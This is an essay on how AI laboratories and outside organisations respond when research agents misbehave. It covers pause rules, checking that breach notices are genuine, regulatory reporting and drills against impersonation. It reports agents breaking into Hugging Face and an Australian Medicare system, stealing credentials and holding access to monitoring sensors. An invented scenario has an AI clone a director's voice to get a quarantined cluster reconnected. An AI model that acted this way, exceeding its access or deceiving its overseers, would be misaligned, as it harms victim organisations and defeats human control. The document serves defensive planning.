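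Since July, OpenAI has had a rule that favours stopping. Its software monitors a model's actions and written reasoning, and pages the safety, security and research teams if it detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary. If they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The rule reverses the burden of proof, so the on-call staff who let the test continue on 27 June would now have to show first that a severe alert was false. On 19 July, about five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first attempts to stop the test runs. If that alert had counted as severe enough, a 30-minute limit would have required a pause more than two hours before the agents read the 956 secrets. OpenAI reports that its current monitoring would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before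 the models breached Hugging Face's systems. That is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the monitoring after learning what the agents had done.

Thirty minutes is still a long time to let an active model run. OpenAI also allows up to 30 minutes to issue an alert after the monitoring detects something concerning, so an hour could pass before anyone has to pause. In July, the agents needed less than an hour to get from a stolen VPN key to a working chat token. Given the illustrative costs above, staff should pause first and investigate afterwards, unless nearly all severe alerts turn out to be false.

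Anthropic does stop first in some cases. When its software detects a model trying to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Ending one task is much less disruptive than pausing a large training run, which may partly explain why the two companies act in a different order. Anthropic also admits that its reviewers wrongly dismissed some warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, and it is tightening the criteria for dismissing them. OpenAI's rule has a similar weakness because it relies on tired people to decide what counts as conclusive.

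OpenAI is working on software that would end an evaluation automatically if the staff it pages don't respond within a short time. An adversary could then no longer keep an evaluation running by blocking the staff's phones. The Next Web (2026) reports that the company's eventual goal is fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems. An automatic stop doesn't require authenticating a caller, but it does require authenticating the alert, and in July the agents held credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security-monitoring tool. Someone who could fake alerts might be able to shut down evaluations at will, though in most cases that would be better than someone being able to suppress alerts.

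Both companies have been much slower to restart. After the incident, OpenAI paused many research workloads and considered each one separately before letting it resume, and a significant number were still paused on 18 August. Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, and some were still waiting for a manual review at the end of August. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, a new model must pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use it, so the company now requires positive evidence before a first start as well.

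Neither company has made clear who can give these orders. OpenAI lets the staff it pages end an experiment, and plans to clarify "decision rights" for pausing activity, isolating systems, notifying others and approving restoration. That is the right list, but the report doesn't name the roles that will hold these rights. Anthropic's August post describes its pauses and its conditions for restarting, but doesn't identify who may order a pause or a restart. An outsider therefore can't tell whether one person at either company could restart a model alone. The companies may have good reasons not to publish names, since that would show an adversary whom to imitate, but they could publish the number of approvals required.

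Google DeepMind also assumes in its roadmap, for planning purposes, that a powerful agent might try to evade oversight, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind prepares for rogue AI agents* (2026). The article reports that companies may eventually need systems to limit or shut down an agent in real time.

Older safety policies mostly concern slower decisions. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes commitments to halt development or deployment if a model gains dangerous capabilities before safeguards are ready. *We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to* (2025) reports that Anthropic's policy at the time required the chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer (who oversaw the policy) and the board to sign off on a report about a model that had crossed a capability threshold. They had much longer to decide than staff would have during a night-time incident.

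Some of these commitments have since weakened. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that in February 2026 Anthropic replaced an automatic trigger for pausing development with more flexible responses. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). They covered whole development programmes, so a company could abandon one and still stop a misbehaving run promptly. But staff might be more reluctant to stop an expensive run on an unconfirmed order if they thought their employer put speed first.

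Stop orders may soon come from governments too. The Next Web reports that on 2 August the European Commission gained the power to make companies withdraw or recall general-purpose models in the EU. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a US bill that would let the Homeland Security Department order emergency action against a dangerous system. An engineer who received such an order at 02:00 could apply the same rule and pause a research run before confirming the order. Withdrawing a public product would do far more harm if the order were false, so he should leave that decision to the incident commander.

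## How can an outside organisation tell that an incident notice is genuine?

When a laboratory warns an outside organisation that the laboratory's model has broken into its systems, the recipient may never have dealt with the laboratory before, and an impostor could write much the same email. Colleagues, by contrast, can exchange keys and phone numbers in advance. In July 2026, OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their investigations the same day they compared evidence. In September, an Australian government agency took 12 days to contact OpenAI after the company emailed it a warning.

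### Matching evidence at Hugging Face

Hugging Face published its notice about the July intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. That is a routine question, but an intruder would also want the answer, because it would show how much the victim has discovered.

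In the second contact, on 20 July, OpenAI's responders warned that they had found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had kept in an account with an outside storage service. They asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials, two of which it had already replaced during its own response. Hugging Face also reported that its investigation had turned up the same storage account and the network name of OpenAI's package store.

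A hoaxer working from the public notice could not have guessed those credentials, so the match showed that the sender had seen data from the intrusion. Whether it showed anything more depends on who else could have seen that data. The agents had found some Hugging Face credentials on public web pages, and at least some of their files in the storage account were publicly accessible. A stranger who found those files could have sent a similar warning. OpenAI does not say whether the two matching credentials had ever been public.

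The intruder certainly has the data. Suppose Hugging Face at first puts the chance that the sender is a genuine investigator at 60%, a hoaxer at 38% and the intruder at 2%. If investigators and intruders can always produce a matching credential and hoaxers never can, a match rules out only the hoaxers. The chance that the sender is a genuine investigator then rises to 97%, but the chance that it is the intruder also rises, from 2% to 3%.

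That may not matter if the sender only wants Hugging Face to cancel stolen credentials, which an intruder has no reason to ask for. It matters much more if the sender asks which machines Hugging Face has cleaned, or wants it to leave one token active "so that we can trace the attacker". Before agreeing to a request like these, Hugging Face should call someone at OpenAI on a number it recorded when OpenAI became a customer. OpenAI's report does not describe how either company checked whom it was dealing with.

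As with a call-back, the person checking should not supply the answer. If Hugging Face asks "Did you find this storage account?", an impostor can just say yes. OpenAI's report does not make clear which company named the account first.

Sending a live credential by email creates another copy for someone to steal. The two companies could compare credentials without sending them:

1. Hugging Face sends OpenAI a fresh random number.
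2. OpenAI computes a hash of that number, its own name and the credential, and sends back the result.
3. Hugging Face repeats the computation for each credential on its list and looks for a match.

The fresh number prevents replay. The method works for long random credentials but not for a network name, because an eavesdropper could hash a million likely names and see which one matches. An intruder who has the credential would still pass the check.

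### An email to a public inbox

Services Australia runs Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into the agency's Medicare statistics system and retrieved non-public data. The government said the agent did not access personal information, according to Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026).

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the warning from almost 100 pages of emails and texts released in parliament. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) adds later dates reported by the Guardian. Times are given in Australian local time, which is why some accounts date the intrusion to 18 June.

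| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June, about 04:00 to 05:00 | The agent enters the system |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident internally |
| 10 September, 02:42 | OpenAI emails an inbox for security tips from the public |
| 11 September, 14:12 | Staff find the email in a daily check |
| 14 September | They start testing whether the flaw it describes is real |
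| 15 September | They confirm the flaw, and the agency notifies the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles national cybersecurity |
| 22 September | The agency first contacts OpenAI for details |

A daily check should find an email within about 24 hours, but this one was found after more than 35. Either nobody checked the inbox on 10 September or somebody overlooked the email.

It is unclear whether anyone doubted that OpenAI had sent the email. Information Age's entries up to 15 September describe staff sorting the email and testing the flaw, and mention no questions about the sender. Someone may have asked a colleague whether it was a hoax without leaving a record. The delay is weak evidence of doubt, because a busy team could have taken just as long over an email it believed was genuine.

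Testing the flaw first was sensible because staff could safely investigate and repair it no matter who had reported it. This took little effort compared with the harm that ignoring a real flaw could have caused.

However, this test could not confirm everything in the email. Landymore (2026), in *Here's the Email You Get When an OpenAI Model Hacks Your Organization*, quotes its assurance that OpenAI had found "no evidence that the model accessed patient-level records". An intruder who had stolen records through the same flaw could have sent an almost identical email in OpenAI's name, hoping that the agency would fix the flaw and stop looking. To rule this out, the agency needed either its own logs or evidence that was proven to come from OpenAI. According to Fortune, the government was not confident that it knew what the agent had done until a technical briefing with OpenAI on 22 September.

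The email had offered such a briefing from the start. It also mentioned a small test file that the agent had created on the server. If the agency's logs recorded the file, staff could have asked OpenAI for its name and creation time and checked the answer against them. As at Hugging Face, a match would have ruled out a hoaxer but not the intruder.

Landymore reports that the email was signed "OpenAI Security Team", so the signature did not give the agency a particular person to call back. Stoian (2026), in *Ironia OpenAI*, reports that an AI system wrote the email. If so, its style was no help either, since software for detecting AI-written text could have flagged a genuine warning. The agency needed to know whether OpenAI had approved the email, regardless of who or what drafted it.

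Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, objected to both the delay and the use of a generic inbox as the only means of notification (Smalley and Greig, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, 2026). OpenAI apologised for its handling of the response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Smalley and Greig report that the company had wanted to finish investigating and give the government a full account, but accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. It also told an Australian inquiry that its initial responses "fell short" (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, 2026).

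Better authentication could have shortened only the last 12 days of the delay, between OpenAI's email and the agency's first contact with OpenAI, because only that period depended on how the agency handled the warning. By the dates in the table, about eight weeks had already passed before OpenAI recorded the incident, and another four before it sent the email.

### What existing tools would have changed

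Many organisations list an address for security reports on their websites. Under a 2022 standard, security.txt, these details go in a text file at a fixed location. The file has an expiry date and can carry a digital signature.

A published contact gives senders somewhere to write, but it doesn't help the recipient verify who sent a message. Services Australia already had a suitable inbox, and OpenAI used it. This is a normal way to report a flaw, but OpenAI was also reporting that its own model had used the flaw to break in, which deserved a call to someone who could act on it that day.

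Recipients can also use published contacts to check a notice. On 11 September, staff at Services Australia could have ignored any contact details in the email, found OpenAI's security contact on its official website, and asked whether the company had sent the warning. This call-back between organisations could have settled whether the sender was genuine and started the briefing well before 22 September. It would fail only if the adversary controlled the website or whoever answered.

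**Signed email.** Most large companies' mail servers already sign outgoing messages. The recipient's server checks the signature with a public key that it looks up in the internet's directory of domain names. Staff at either end don't have to do anything.

A valid signature shows that an authorised server for a particular domain sent the message. It does not show that the domain is the right one, because an impostor can register a similar name and sign messages from it. It also does not show that a person at the company approved the message. This is a particular problem in an AI incident, because the model under investigation may have been running inside the company that sends the warning. If an agent at level 3 wrote from a real employee's account, the signature would be valid.

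A security officer could instead sign the notice with a hardware key kept away from the mail system. The recipient would need the matching public key from a source it already trusted. In the Australian case, either kind of signature could have resolved a doubt about the sender, but neither would have made anyone open the email sooner.

Many countries have a national response team that receives reports of security incidents and passes them to the organisations affected. A laboratory can warn a team that already knows it, and the team can then call the victim on a number it has on file.

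Putting one national team between laboratories and outside organisations reduces the number of relationships that people have to set up in advance. If 10 laboratories each exchanged contacts with 1,000 organisations, they would need 10,000 arrangements. With the national team in the middle, they would need 1,010.

If OpenAI had warned the Australian Signals Directorate when it emailed Services Australia, the directorate would have heard five days earlier and might have passed the news on faster. Information Age reports that the prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute took nine days to learn of the incident.

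That is not certain, though. *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the prime minister's department, found that the government's procedures worked well for malicious attacks but were not designed to recognise a new kind of incident like this one. The directorate might also have treated the email as an ordinary report of a flaw.

A go-between can also make a successful fraud worse, because if an impostor convinces the national team, the victim receives the false warning from an organisation it trusts. The team should therefore tell the victim what it has checked. "We have called OpenAI and it confirms sending this" gives the victim much more assurance than "We have received this report".

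A laboratory and an organisation that deal with each other regularly can exchange and record names, phone numbers and public keys in advance. OpenAI was already a Hugging Face customer, so the two companies could easily have done this. With the same arrangement, a named duty officer at Services Australia could have received a call on 10 September and checked it by ringing OpenAI's recorded number.

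Senior people in the two organisations may already have a way to talk. Bot Mutiny cites a Guardian report that Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September. By Marles's account, Altman did not mention the breach. A warning in person would have left little doubt about who was giving it, but Altman could have given one only if he knew about the incident.

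PM&C recommends that the government work with OpenAI's Australian taskforce and explore secondments and staff exchanges with AI companies. The aim is general information sharing, but people who have worked together are also much easier to authenticate in an emergency. They would still need to record each other's details and update them when someone changes jobs.

No laboratory can arrange contacts in advance with every organisation its agents might reach. Smalley and Greig report that OpenAI's agents also breached a New South Wales crime statistics bureau and Victoria's health department, and that Anthropic's agents had compromised at least three organisations. Advance contacts suit regular partners such as Hugging Face, but for other organisations it is probably better to go through a national team.

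Genuine warnings will also compete for attention with more reports of flaws found by AI. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) describes OpenAI's five-stage plan for handling such reports, under which the people who maintain the software decide who learns of a flaw first. The maintainers then have to authenticate those people too, because attackers would also want early notice.

### Reporting to a regulator

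Regulators can make authentication easier by dealing with companies before an incident. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission when a general-purpose model reaches the threshold for systemic risk. Developers based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there before they put such a model on the market. When a developer later reports a serious incident to the Commission's AI Office, staff should already have a contact on file whom they can call to confirm the report is genuine, though the Act does not require them to do so.

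California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The law specifies what a report should contain, such as the date and a short description, but not how the office should confirm who sent it. Large developers must also send the office regular summaries of some risk assessments, and the office could record their contacts when they do.

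The Californian office must also accept reports from members of the public, so it cannot insist on a company key or a registered number. It could look in those reports for evidence it can check, and perhaps use personhood credentials to decide which to read first. It would make sense to treat a report sent in a developer's name as a public tip until the office has called the developer back.

Reports under either law go to authorities, which may not pass them to the organisation that the model broke into, so a victim in Services Australia's position would still need a separate warning.

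PM&C found the timing and method of OpenAI's notice inadequate, and recommends that Australia consider compulsory reporting with deadlines. Deadlines would make it harder to authenticate a report by its evidence, because a laboratory that has just discovered an incident may have little to show. The recipient would have to rely more on the channel through which the report arrived. With a trusted channel, OpenAI could have called the Australian Signals Directorate in mid-August, described the flaw and the date of the intrusion, and sent the rest of the evidence as it found it.

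## What should laboratories rehearse, and does rehearsal work?

Several groups have rehearsed AI emergencies since 2025, mostly with officials deciding what their governments should do. The published accounts don't describe anyone practising how to check whether a colleague's call is genuine. Studies suggest that training people to spot fakes helps very little, and hardly any research has tested whether practising a fixed check helps more.

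### What people have rehearsed so far

Most of these rehearsals were tabletop exercises, in which a team talks through its decisions in an invented incident. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, ran one in Washington on 8 April 2025. Its account, *Responding to the Unknown* (2025), describes players taking the roles of the CIA, the State Department and foreign governments. They received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI laboratory and had to decide how far to trust it. One participant said afterwards that there was "no plan, no manual" for such events. The account does not mention faked messages between colleagues.

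The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) ran another exercise in June 2025. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) concludes from the two exercises that monitoring and response lag well behind what models can do. Its *AI Loss of Control Risk*, published six months earlier, drew a narrower conclusion, that people know too little about the consequences of losing control. That conclusion is easier to support, because a role-play can reveal what the players don't know but can't measure how well monitoring works.

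The research organisation RAND ran exercises closer to the engineer's problem. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four two-hour exercises in which analysts and current and former US officials advised the president during a simulated cyberattack by rogue AI agents. In one, players pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications, and asked for a secure and trusted way to communicate. The exercise was only a discussion, so they never had to use one.

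RAND has also run exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) report in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* that the officials wanted to agree in advance on what counts as a national crisis. Without such a threshold, they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it.

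Written guidance has a similar gap. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends that AI developers write clear escalation protocols and practise them regularly. RAND's summary of the report does not mention impersonation of staff. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) explains how to contain an AI system that has escaped control. It warns that a contained system may use deception or persuasion to avoid removal, but does not discuss a system posing as a responder. It also leaves out "verification", by which Gruetzemacher seems to mean confirming what is happening rather than who is calling.

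It is less clear whether any laboratory's published framework covers impersonation. Gruetzemacher names the main safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and urges developers to write separate ones for managing incidents. This suggests that in May 2026 he thought the existing frameworks were not enough, but he did not assess them for impersonation. Laboratories may also have unpublished procedures.

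### Does training work?

The best evidence comes from phishing training. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with over 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health. The hospital system sent them ten different imitation phishing emails over eight months. Anyone who clicked saw one of four kinds of training page or, in the control group, an ordinary error message.

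On average, the trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. Click rates depended far more on the email. About 2% of staff clicked on a message about their Outlook password, while about 31% clicked on one about the holiday policy. Staff completed only 24% of the training sessions, and over half the sessions ended within ten seconds.

People who finished interactive training were 19% less likely to click on a later email than people who received it but didn't finish. Ho and colleagues think the training itself may have helped, since finishing a plain web page had no such benefit. But the interactive version took more effort to finish, so the people who finished it may already have been more careful.

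Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, report another large study in which training was ineffective. Ho and colleagues also describe a 15-month study of 14,000 employees in which trained employees did worse than untrained ones. In a smaller follow-up, training helped no more than an email warning of consequences for failing again, so most of the benefit may have come from the reminder.

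There seems to be no published trial of drills in which staff practise checking a colleague whose voice may be cloned. The nearest study is an experiment with human callers at a Dutch university. In *Telephone-based social engineering attacks*, Bullée, Montoya and colleagues had students phone 48 staff, claim that their computers were sending spam, and ask them to download a program. Some of the staff had received a leaflet about scams and a card holder with the words "Verify all requests".

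| When staff received the warning | Number called | Number who complied |
|---|---|---|
| No warning, or none they remembered | 26 | 12 (46%) |
| One week before the call | 11 | 1 (9%) |
| Two weeks before the call | 11 | 6 (55%) |

The warning seems to have worked for a week and then worn off, but the groups were so small that one more person complying would have doubled the 9% compliance rate. Bullée and colleagues also counted people who had forgotten the warning as unwarned, which probably makes the warning look more effective than it was.

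A warning may not be enough against an AI caller either. *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (Figueiredo and Carvalho, 2024) tested an automated phone system on 240 people. The system persuaded many of them to reveal sensitive information, including some the researchers had explicitly warned about such calls.

All of this evidence concerns people deciding whether a message or caller seems suspicious. A fixed procedure requires less judgment. If the engineer always hangs up and calls the director's number on file before reconnecting anything, he doesn't have to decide whether her voice is real. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) recommends training people in verification and reporting for a similar reason, but did not test such training.

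People lose practised skills over time. Bullée and colleagues cite a study of 192 pilots whose handling of emergency and normal manoeuvres was worse 12 months after training than after six. In another, medical students had lost some of their resuscitation skill after ten weeks. Neither group faces an opponent trying to talk them out of the procedure, so these studies are only a rough guide to how often responders should practise.

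Technical safeguards don't fade in the same way. According to UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don’t Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams*, the researchers would rather organisations invested in two-factor authentication and in password managers that work only on the correct website. For a laboratory, the equivalent is a system that blocks a model's reconnection until two people approve the order.

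The strongest reason to hold drills is probably that they reveal wrong phone numbers, flat batteries and approval systems that don't work, which would make them useful even if they taught nobody anything.

### A programme of drills

The programme below is based on this evidence and on the weaknesses of the methods described earlier. It is not established practice, and nobody appears to have tested it as a whole. The staff times are rough guesses for a team of twelve.

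| Drill | Staff time | How often | What to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach every responder by the backup channel | 1 hour | Monthly | Share reached within 15 minutes; wrong numbers; flat batteries |
| Verify a caller | 6 hours | Quarterly | Time to verify; false acceptances; false rejections |
| Replace a lost device | 8 hours | Twice a year | Time to suspend the old key; time to record a new one; impostors given a key; genuine owners refused |
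| Refuse a false order from a senior person | 12 hours | Twice a year | False orders obeyed; genuine orders refused; time to alert the incident commander |
| Work a full day without the identity provider | 96 hours | Yearly | Tasks that failed; time to reach the whole team; returns to the normal chat |

If each of the twelve responders has a 90% chance of answering, the chance that all of them answer is 0.9¹², or about 28%, so the team should also record whether it reached someone for each essential role. At least one of these drills a year should take place at night, when responders may have their phones on silent.

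A drill organiser can clone the voices of colleagues who agree to it, so that participants can practise verifying callers. At least half the calls should come from the real colleagues and the rest from the clones, in random order, because if every call were fake, someone who refused them all would get a perfect score. Real colleagues should sometimes call on a bad line or with a cold, because a nervous team is likely to reject those calls. *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams* identifies faking the number on the recipient's screen as an especially effective trick, so participants should assume that a fake call will also show the right name.

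Small drills can give a team too much confidence. A team that rejects all 20 impostors in a drill could still have a false acceptance rate of about 14%, because a team with that rate would reject 20 in a row about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). Rejecting 60 impostors without a mistake would lower the 14% to about 5%. A laboratory can reach 60 by pooling results from several teams or from a year of drills.

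The first round should also take place before anyone has practised, to give a baseline. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025), a year-long study of phishing tests, measured its baseline this way, before mandatory training began. A few stories should stay the same from year to year. Otherwise, a team's score could improve just because the later fakes were easier.

In the lost-device drill, a responder seals her phone in an envelope and asks the help desk for a replacement. On another day, someone pretending to be her makes the same request. The laboratory needs both versions because a team can replace devices very quickly by not checking anything.

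The false order should come from someone whom staff would find awkward to refuse. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) suggests a role-play in which a "CEO" orders an urgent transfer and the team then runs the checks. In a laboratory, the chief executive could make the call herself and press the engineer to reconnect a test machine without the second approval. The drill should also include stop orders, which the engineer should obey at once and check afterwards, because rehearsing only refusals may teach him to refuse everything.

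Working without the identity provider takes far more staff time than any other drill. The response team spends a day using only its spare devices and printed lists while the rest of the company works normally. The drill is mainly meant to find hidden dependencies, such as an emergency contact list that opens only after a company sign-in. A laboratory that can't spare a day could start with two hours.

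A tabletop exercise is an easy way to prepare for any of these. Players in RAND's two-round exercises needed no preparation. In a laboratory's version, the team could manage an incident in the first round, then learn in the second that every message from the director since midnight was fake.

### The 02:00 call, twice

In this version of the scenario, the caller is an AI system with a clone of the director's voice and a stolen token that lets it read her chat messages and post as her. The events are invented, and they illustrate which steps take time rather than how often a protocol would succeed.

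Without a protocol:

- **02:00** The phone wakes the engineer, and the screen shows the director's name. She tells him to restore network access to cluster 7 because the shutdown is ruining an evaluation.
- **02:02** The same order appears in chat under her name.
- **02:03** He asks in chat whether it is really her. The adversary answers yes, then deletes the exchange.
- **02:04** He asks whether the incident commander agrees. The caller says the commander has gone to bed, and adds a "security lead" to the line who supports the order.
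- **02:07** He restores access.
- **02:08** The caller thanks him and asks him to keep the chat quiet so that people can sleep.
- **07:40** The real director opens her laptop and asks why cluster 7 is online. The model has had network access for over five and a half hours.

The engineer asked two sensible questions, but the adversary answered both.

With a protocol:

- **02:00** The same voice gives the same order.
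- **02:01** The engineer reads the card beside his bed. It tells him to pause a run whenever someone asks, but to reconnect nothing until two approvers have confirmed the exact order. He says he will ring back and hangs up.
- **02:03** He dials the director's number from the printed list, and a stranger answers. She changed her number in August and nobody reprinted the list.
- **02:05** The caller rings again and offers him her "new number". The adversary has read about the change in chat, so the story sounds right, and he nearly writes the number down. The card says never to use a number from the caller, so he hangs up again.
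- **02:07** He reaches the incident commander on a recorded number and asks what orders the commander has given tonight. There have been none since the shutdown.
- **02:08** The commander reads him a random number to check who he is. He mistypes a digit and his code fails. A second attempt with a new number works at 02:10.
- **02:11** The commander opens the backup channel on the team's spare phones and tells everyone to ignore the company chat.
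- **02:16** A caller who sounds like the head of infrastructure orders the engineer to pause an unrelated training run. He pauses it at once and reports this on the backup channel, where the real head of infrastructure replies that she didn't call.
- **02:24** A colleague reaches the director on her home number. She has given no orders tonight.
- **02:30** Staff begin revoking the chat tokens. Cluster 7 is still disconnected.
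- **09:00** A second approver wakes up, and the training run restarts after nearly seven hours.

The engineer lost several minutes to the old phone number, which also gave the adversary a chance to offer its own. A monthly test of the printed list would probably have revealed the mistake in September. The false pause was also a loss, one that comes with stopping first and checking afterwards.

### Costs and objections

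Some staff will resent a test in which their employer deceives them. Google's *On Fire Drills and Phishing Tests* (2024) compares phishing tests to early fire tests, since replaced by announced training and posted evacuation plans. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024) found that phishing training can leave employees with misunderstandings and overconfidence. Ho and colleagues, however, cite interviews in which employees viewed the exercises favourably, though the interviewees had volunteered.

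Announcing every drill avoids deceiving staff, but then the laboratory can't tell whether they would start the check without prompting. A reasonable compromise is to announce the month but not the day, get consent from anyone whose voice the organisers clone, and never punish an individual for failing. The organisers should delete the cloned voices afterwards, since an adversary that found them could use them immediately.

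An adversary could also use a drill as a pretext, telling an engineer, "This is only a drill, so go ahead and reconnect the model." The laboratory therefore needs a rule that drills never involve a live model or its network. If a caller mentions a drill and asks for a real change, the engineer should refuse and report the call. Organisers should also cancel any planned drill as soon as a real incident begins.

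Ho and colleagues found no sign of fatigue among staff, who completed 23% of their first training sessions and 24% of later ones. Fatigue is still a reasonable worry for drills, because answering the phone at 03:00 is much more tiring than closing a web page. Night drills should therefore be rare and followed by time off. CREST's *Psychological manipulation* reports that one round of awareness training is too little and that repeating the same message doesn't work either, so each drill should use a different story but practise the same check.

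Checks also slow the response. If a team receives 200 instructions in an incident and spends two minutes verifying each, it loses 400 minutes of staff time. If only one in ten could do serious harm, checking just those takes 40 minutes. The laboratory should keep the list of instructions that need checking short and measure the delay in each drill. If verification regularly takes ten minutes, tired people will find ways to avoid it.

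Senior people may be the hardest to persuade, because they are busy and used to being recognised. But exempting the chief executive would also help anyone imitating her. She should take part in the drills and publicly thank the first person who refuses her. Ideally, the approval system would not allow exemptions at all, so that engineers never had to decide whether someone was important enough for one.

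The last difficulty is keeping the protocol's secrets from the models. Laboratory models may work with staff documents, code and chat. IST describes an internal OpenAI model that was instructed to post its results only to Slack, so a model may even have legitimate access to the team's chat. A contact list on the company wiki is convenient for responders, but a misbehaving model may also be able to read it.

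The rules should be safe to reveal, so the laboratory can teach them openly. An adversary gains little from knowing that a reconnection needs two approvals and a code that includes the order, provided it can't produce the code or approve the order itself. The laboratory should keep the phone numbers, printed codes, recovery codes and duress phrases on paper or on the spare devices.

Drill results need the same care, because an adversary who saw which people accepted a cloned voice, and which story fooled them, would know whom to call. The team can publish overall error rates and keep the names on paper. Paper lists are a nuisance to update, as the director's old number shows, so someone should hand out corrected lists at a meeting every few months and shred the old ones.
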